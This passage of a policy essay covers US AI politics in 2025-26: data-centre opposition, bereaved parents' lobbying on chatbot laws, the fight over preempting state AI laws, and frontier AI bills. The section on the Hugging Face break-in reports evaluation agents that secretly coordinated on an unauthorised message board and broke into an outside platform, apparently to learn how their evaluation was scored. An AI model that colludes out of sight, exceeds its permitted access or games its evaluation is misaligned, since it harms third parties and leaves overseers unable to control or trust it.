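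Heatmap, a news organisation that covers energy, used a stricter measure and counted at least 25 projects that developers cancelled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. Even this count may overstate what protesters achieved, because developers sometimes propose the same data centre at several sites, planning to drop most of them.

Public opinion is much clearer. A Gallup poll published in May 2026 found that about seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area, while only about a quarter were in favour. Nearly half of all respondents were strongly opposed. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans were opposed, and the majority was larger among Democrats. More people objected to a nearby data centre than to a nearby nuclear power plant.

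Local politicians have responded quickly. In August 2025, Tucson, a Democratic city, unanimously rejected a large data centre project, and St. Charles, in a Republican county in Missouri, banned new data centres for a year. That November, Georgia's voters replaced two Republicans on the commission that regulates electricity prices with Democrats, who won more than 60% of the vote after a campaign largely about bills. In Washington, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed making large data centres find power outside the public grid, and Trump persuaded leading companies to pledge to pay for the electricity they need.

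These neighbours don't need the standing of a bereaved parent, because councillors listen to people who live and vote in their ward. House members similarly took up treatment bills when more of their constituents were dying of opioids. The neighbours' weakness is that their interests diverge as soon as a developer moves on. Most people who opposed a data centre in Tucson gain nothing by stopping one in Ohio, and a landowner or a county treasurer may badly want the money.

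### The break-in at Hugging Face

People who worry about losing control of AI can point to incidents in 2026, but hardly any victims. The most alarming incident began in July as a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

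This incident is much closer to what campaigners on catastrophic AI risk fear than Adam Raine's death is. The systems acted together, against their developer's intentions, on computers outside its control. But the victim was a company, Hugging Face. No one was bereaved, and the company's engineers would not attract the public sympathy that a grieving family does.

The eight states that sued OpenAI in October cited the incident as evidence of "rogue" agents, and Iowa's Republican attorney general added a separate claim about how the company tests autonomous agents. California's Democratic attorney general sued in November, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. So officials in both parties acted on a near miss with no identified human victim, as Congress did after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. In the eight states' complaints, though, the agents are one concern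 among many, and harm to children gets far more emphasis.

This behaviour lacks identifiable victims partly because developers and testers try to catch it before anyone is hurt. The cases they catch end up in technical reports. So far, the cases they miss have mostly damaged data and computer systems, and the harm is spread thinly over people who may never learn that an AI agent was involved. By contrast, if a hospital cancelled a patient's operation because of an attack by escaped agents, she could say what she had lost and who had made the agents.

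A case involving an older kind of automation suggests that such victims could be effective. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software using false readings from a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down while the pilots fought to raise them. Relatives carried photographs of the dead into congressional hearings, and in December 2020 Congress tightened the certification of new aircraft with bipartisan support. The software was not AI and had no aims of its own, but it took control from the people on board. Boeing was also an obvious culprit, and safer aircraft threatened neither party's voters.

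### The school in Minab

One 2026 disaster connected with AI killed far more children than died at Newtown. During the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February, an American strike hit a school in the southern city of Minab and killed about 120 children. The US military was using Maven, the software company Palantir's AI system for intelligence and targeting. Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

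It is unclear how much AI contributed to these deaths. According to press reports citing American officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly included Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

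If those reports are right, people trusted a system too much and worked too fast to check it, but no machine escaped human control. Some researchers would still count this as an early form of losing control, because an officer who approves targets faster than he can examine them isn't really making the decision. Others would call it an ordinary wartime mistake, of a kind armies also made when they used paper maps.

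The politics are even less favourable. The children were blameless, but the American military killed them, under a president whose party supported the war. In an early March Senate vote on whether to halt the war, all but one Republican voted to let it continue and all but one Democrat voted to stop it. A senator who blames AI for the deaths is therefore also taking a position on the war. The parents who could speak about what happened live in a country the United States was bombing, have no representative in Congress and cannot easily visit one. In the experiment by Majumder and colleagues, Americans offered less even to sick children if the text called them Russian.

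## Whether present-day victims can speak for catastrophic risk

Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine have already spoken to Congress, which the parents of Minab cannot easily do. Campaigners on catastrophic AI risk could ask people like Garcia and Raine to support a wider cause. A mother who blames a chatbot for her son's death can tell legislators that a company released a product it did not understand, and that nobody outside the company had checked it. Both complaints also apply to frontier models, the most capable systems that AI companies build. Under this proposal, concern about children would bring in voters and legislators who would ignore a warning about extinction, and the rules they support could later be extended to frontier models.

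Laws have widened in a similar way before. Britain's Online Safety Act covers far more than the posts Molly Russell saw. The two concerns can also coexist. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe did not make people worry less about immediate harms. In the United States, though, such an alliance has had its clearest success in stopping a law.

### The fight over state AI laws

Most American rules on AI come from the states. Many AI companies would prefer a single national standard and have sought preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use President Trump's tax and spending bill to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. A later version would have denied federal money for broadband or AI infrastructure to states that kept regulating AI.

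Bereaved parents lobbied against this moratorium. Garcia warned in a letter that companies could sell dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). She sent it to Ashley Moody, a Republican senator from her own state, Florida (Dupré, *Mother of Teen Who Died By Suicide After Interacting with Chatbots*).

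To win over Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, Ted Cruz agreed to a five-year moratorium on state AI laws, with exceptions for laws protecting children and performers. But a state law would be exempt only if it put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. More than 130 organisations objected that a law written to control AI is meant to burden it. They included AI safety groups such as Encode and the Future of Life Institute, and foundations set up in memory of dead children. Blackburn abandoned the deal within two days. Axios (2025) reported that she feared it would let large companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives." She and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, moved to delete the whole provision, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so.

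That margin overstates how much senators agreed. Cruz voted to delete his own proposal once it was bound to lose, and said the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said the moratorium had looked as if it might survive just hours earlier.

The parents were also only one of several influences. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the moratorium's opponents. These officials had their own powers to defend. Tennessee's music industry wanted to keep a state law against cloning singers' voices. Blackburn's (2025) *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* justifies the vote by citing copyright, stolen voices and AI-generated sexual images of children,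 and does not mention catastrophe.

Even so, the vote left states free to act on catastrophic risk. California adopted its frontier law, SB 53, that September, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December. The moratorium would have penalised both states for enforcing these laws. Parents worried about chatbots had helped keep rules on bioweapons and escaped AI agents possible, whether or not they had such dangers in mind.

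Supporters of preemption then took more care to spare laws protecting children. The American Prospect (2026) reports that Republicans tried again to pass preemption in December 2025 and failed. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked officials to draft a federal law that would override many of them but not those on child safety. In March 2026 the White House published a fuller plan, which the law firm Proskauer (2026) describes as covering both child safety and preemption.

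According to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*, Tennessee's legislators gutted a frontier bill after the White House intervened, and frontier bills in Nebraska, Florida and Utah stalled or changed under similar pressure. The administration let rules on companion chatbots go ahead. In 2025 concern for children had helped protect every kind of state AI law, but by spring 2026 it mainly protected laws about children.

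*White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) describes an explicit trade that the White House offered in June 2026. States would lose the power to regulate AI for three years, and in return Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act, age verification and a law against unauthorised digital copies of people. Blackburn was negotiating the package, and her office told Axios that it would not override every state law on AI or child safety.

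Parents who had campaigned for the Kids Online Safety Act since 2022 could now get it by giving up state laws that mattered more to other people. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reports that the parents' allies in child-safety groups were uncomfortable with overriding state laws. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media told Axios that a weak federal law combined with preemption was "a nonstarter." The groups also had a self-interested reason to refuse, because states had done more for children than Congress had.

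A separate draft from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026) reports that legislators from 42 states opposed it. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they wrote of parents struggling to protect children from chatbots "that recommend violence and self-harm." They used present-day harm to defend laws on frontier models, much as the proposal recommends. By early December 2026 Congress had passed neither preemption plan, and the news site Transformer reported that Trahan's latest bill would leave stronger state laws in place.

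### The September letter and the lawsuits

On 16 September 2026 a coalition went beyond defending state laws and asked for binding federal rules on frontier AI. In a letter to Senate leaders, also published by ARI (2026), it called the risks from the most advanced systems "catastrophic and plausibly existential." The twenty signatories included AI safety groups, Common Sense Media, Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that promotes marriage and family life.

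They asked Congress to let the government set mandatory safety standards, require independent audits, and preserve stronger state laws. About half of them had jointly opposed the 2025 moratorium, which probably helped build the coalition. But the foundations in memory of dead children, which had joined that earlier campaign, did not sign, perhaps because nobody asked them. The signers based their case on the summer's incidents involving AI agents and on whistleblowers' accounts. They mentioned chatbot rules for children only near the end, among other measures that deserved attention.

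The letter is good evidence that organisations concerned with children will support frontier rules, but it had no visible effect on the Senate. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. On 29 September Trump and six companies signed an accord that included voluntary outside audits, but the coalition had wanted the audits to be compulsory.

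Some of the same groups went to court on 12 November. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) names the plaintiffs as Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Heat Initiative, which campaigns against child sexual abuse online. They asked a California judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models.

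The plaintiffs had to show a loss of their own. They say that the companies' conduct forced them to divert staff and money from other work, a kind of injury that California's supreme court accepted in a 2023 case under the same unfair competition law. That may be enough for a judge, but it is a weak basis for public sympathy. The Raines have suffered a far worse loss, but their lawsuit concerns a product their son used, and winning it would not by itself stop OpenAI from training a new model.

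Florida has come closer to connecting present-day victims with catastrophic risk. In June, its Republican attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that a gunman sought advice from ChatGPT before killing two people at Florida State University (Tulfo and Liu, 2026, *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*). By September, the state was also trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in the meantime, which may explain the new demand better than the shooting does.

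### Bereaved parents and frontier rules

Garcia's letter against the moratorium helped frontier laws only indirectly. It is hard to find a bereaved parent who has campaigned for such laws by name.

The nearest example is a letter in which more than 150 parents urged New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, to sign the RAISE Act as the legislature had passed it. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) published the letter on 12 December. The bill would make the largest AI developers publish safety plans, test for extreme risks and report dangerous failures. The parents wrote that some of them had lost children to chatbots and social media, but nearly all signed with a first name and an initial, so readers cannot tell which were bereaved.

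Anonymity is understandable, but it takes away most of a bereaved parent's advantage. A reporter cannot interview "Mary R." about her child, and a senator does not have to face her at a hearing. Hochul signed the bill a week later, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The parents may have encouraged her to sign, but they did not get the version they wanted.

The letter also made the bill sound closer to the parents' own losses than it was. The letter gave a model that encourages self-harm in minors as one example of a "catastrophic failure mode". But the bill defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, so Adam Raine's death would not have met the definition.

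Some families' losses have more in common with catastrophic misuse. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) describes a lawsuit by a father who alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack before the son took his own life. If a court accepted his account, the father could speak from experience about a chatbot encouraging mass killing. His case would be much closer to the risk of bioweapons than that of a parent whose child had confided in a chatbot about depression.

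### Different remedies

Most chatbot laws would do nothing to restrain a frontier model. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from ITIF, a think tank wary of heavy regulation, criticizes the bills for relying on age verification and vague definitions of harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a company's own test, and no child was using them, so neither an age check nor the CHATBOT Act's family accounts would have stopped them.

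These remedies also attract opponents who may not object to rules for frontier AI. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mullin (2026) argues in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* that the bill dictates how parents should supervise teenagers. Campaigners who tied catastrophic risk to such a bill would also face its disputes about privacy and family life.

Supporters of the alliance can reply that some remedies serve both causes. In September 2026 California adopted SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which requires outside child-safety audits of companion chatbots. The same month it created separate systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. Once a state has rules on who may audit an AI company and what the auditor may see, it can apply them to more than one danger. Incident reports and legal protection for whistleblowers can also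 be used this way.

The overlap has limits, since checking how a chatbot responds to a suicidal teenager takes different skills from testing whether it can help design a virus. How easily a law can be widened also depends on its wording. The Online Safety Act was easy to widen because ministers can add to its list of risks, whereas a ban on companion chatbots for minors has no such list. Campaigners who hope to widen a children's law later therefore need the original law to include something like a general duty to test and report.

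### Concessions on children

Companies can also accept rules about children while still resisting other rules. In early 2026, legislators in six states introduced chatbot bills with similar wording, according to Transformer's *Six states, one playbook*. Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. Five of the six exempted chatbots that are part of another service, which could exclude popular products from Google and Meta. The bills also limited victims' ability to sue, and the most restrictive allowed only the state attorney general to enforce the rules.

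Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance warned that legislators would "feel like they did their job" while minors remained unprotected. A trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI objected that Hawaii's version of the rules for children could force companies to verify ages or collect too much data about their users. Whoever is right about privacy, a legislator who votes for such a bill can tell bereaved parents that he has acted, and may then feel less pressure to vote for a harder one.

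Companies do not always concede on child safety before frontier models. Google has proposed federal rules on how chatbots treat minors, including a procedure for questions about self-harm. According to Tech Policy Press, Google also wants a special regulator for frontier AI, while leaving most other harms to existing law. A campaigner against biased hiring software could fairly complain that Google is accepting regulation of catastrophic risk to avoid new rules on other harms.

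Campaigners who accept a concession can still press for more. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reports that Common Sense Media joined OpenAI in backing a California ballot initiative on chatbot protections, and later signed the September letter demanding binding rules on OpenAI's most advanced systems. This eases the worry about campaigners more than the worry about legislators, because the White House has welcomed chatbot laws while opposing frontier laws in the same states.

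### The families' own cause

A family that agreed to talk about chatbots may end up promoting a campaign about bioweapons. Politicians have already let such families down. On Slow Tech Revolution, a witness who testified in Colorado describes lawmakers who are shocked by survivors' stories and then "do nothing, or pass bills that protect Big Tech companies." AI safety groups could let the families down too if they used a child's death to win attention and then directed that attention to a bill the parents had barely read.

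Opponents who hesitate to attack a bereaved mother would find it easier if an AI safety group were paying her. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that the Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on videos and other AI safety content, and that other groups have paid popular YouTube channels. David Sacks already blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI.

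The reply is that parents can decide for themselves what their child's death should mean. It would be condescending to assume that Garcia can understand a chatbot but not a frontier model. She opposed the moratorium under her own name, although it covered much more than her son's case, and explained how the two were connected.

Her example suggests that a family should know what a bill would do, including whether it could have saved their child, and should say so in public. Mark Barden did this when he admitted that background checks would not have saved his son at Sandy Hook. His admission gave senators a reason to vote no, and a parent who spoke for rules on frontier AI would run the same risk. But if campaigners hid the fact that the rules would not have saved the child and an opponent exposed it, the parent would suffer most of the embarrassment.

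### Distrust between campaigners

Some people who work on present-day harms see the money and attention going to catastrophic risk as a problem in itself. Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told the Inquirer that funding for the opposing camps had polarised the field. She thinks this has weakened policy at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more attention. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, sees a risk that many people in AI safety are "too cozy with AI companies." That would count against them with parents who are suing one of those companies.

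The alliance has nevertheless drawn support from across the political spectrum. A declaration of AI priorities that called for keeping humans in charge and making AI companies accountable won endorsements from Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck on the right, Bernie Sanders and Ralph Nader on the left, trade unions, and a conservative think tank. The Inquirer notes that these allies do not necessarily share the AI safety movement's worst fears. They can still support the same law, but they may leave the alliance once their own demands are met.

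Preemption has tested the alliance more severely than any declaration has. Child-safety groups did not take an offer that would have given them much of what they wanted but harmed other campaigners' interests. They would find it harder to refuse a better offer, with strong protections for children and a clean exemption for state child-safety laws. AI safety groups could face the opposite temptation if Congress offered them a regulator for frontier AI in return for weaker rules on chatbots.

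### Laws with and without bereaved supporters

If frontier rules needed bereaved messengers, none should have passed without them. Three states have adopted such rules with little apparent help from victims:

| Law | Main requirements | Victims' part in the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, 2025 | Chatbots disclose that they are not human, procedures for suicidal users | Megan Garcia supported it by name |
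| California SB 1119, 2026 | Crisis protocols, parental controls, outside child-safety audits | Known as Adam's Law |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents | None apparent |
| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Similar plans, incident reports within 72 hours | Parents wrote after the legislature had passed it |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Safety plans, annual independent audits from 2028 | None apparent |

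AI safety groups and sympathetic legislators did most of the work on SB 53, a frontier AI bill that Anthropic endorsed. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. Two weeks later he vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept most companion chatbots away from children. The Raines had supported AB 1064, as had 153 parents who had lost children to social media or AI, according to Common Sense Media's *Families Devastated by Tragedy Urge Governor Newsom to Sign Kids’ Online Safety*. Newsom evidently found it easier to refuse these parents than to refuse a frontier bill with no bereaved parents behind it. SB 53 required much less of companies, mainly that they publish and report things, while AB 1064 might have closed part of a market.

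New York's vote was bipartisan too. The RAISE Act passed the state Senate by 58 votes to 1 and the Assembly by 119 to 22 in June 2025, before the Raines had sued. Democrats held 41 Senate seats and 103 Assembly seats. Even if every Democrat had voted for it, the number of Republicans in favour must have been at least

58 − 41 = 17 in the Senate and 119 − 103 = 16 in the Assembly.

That is most of the 22 Republican senators and about a third of the 47 Republicans in the Assembly. A warning about catastrophe can therefore win votes from both parties even if no grieving parent delivers it, at least when the remedy is modest.

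Children still seem to make agreement easier. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the New York Assembly unanimously passed a bill restricting chatbots for minors. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, had also sponsored the RAISE Act, which 16% of voting Assembly members opposed. The year between the votes brought more lawsuits and more public concern about AI, so the focus on children may not explain the whole difference.

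The contrast between states is larger. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) counts about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, 16 of which became law. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) lists new chatbot laws in Republican-voting Idaho and Nebraska and in Democratic-voting Oregon and Washington. Democrats control the governorship and both chambers in all three states with frontier laws. Victims may explain part of this gap, but the White House also opposed frontier bills in Republican states while accepting chatbot bills there. Without that opposition, Tennessee or Utah might have passed a frontier law even with no bereaved parent supporting it.
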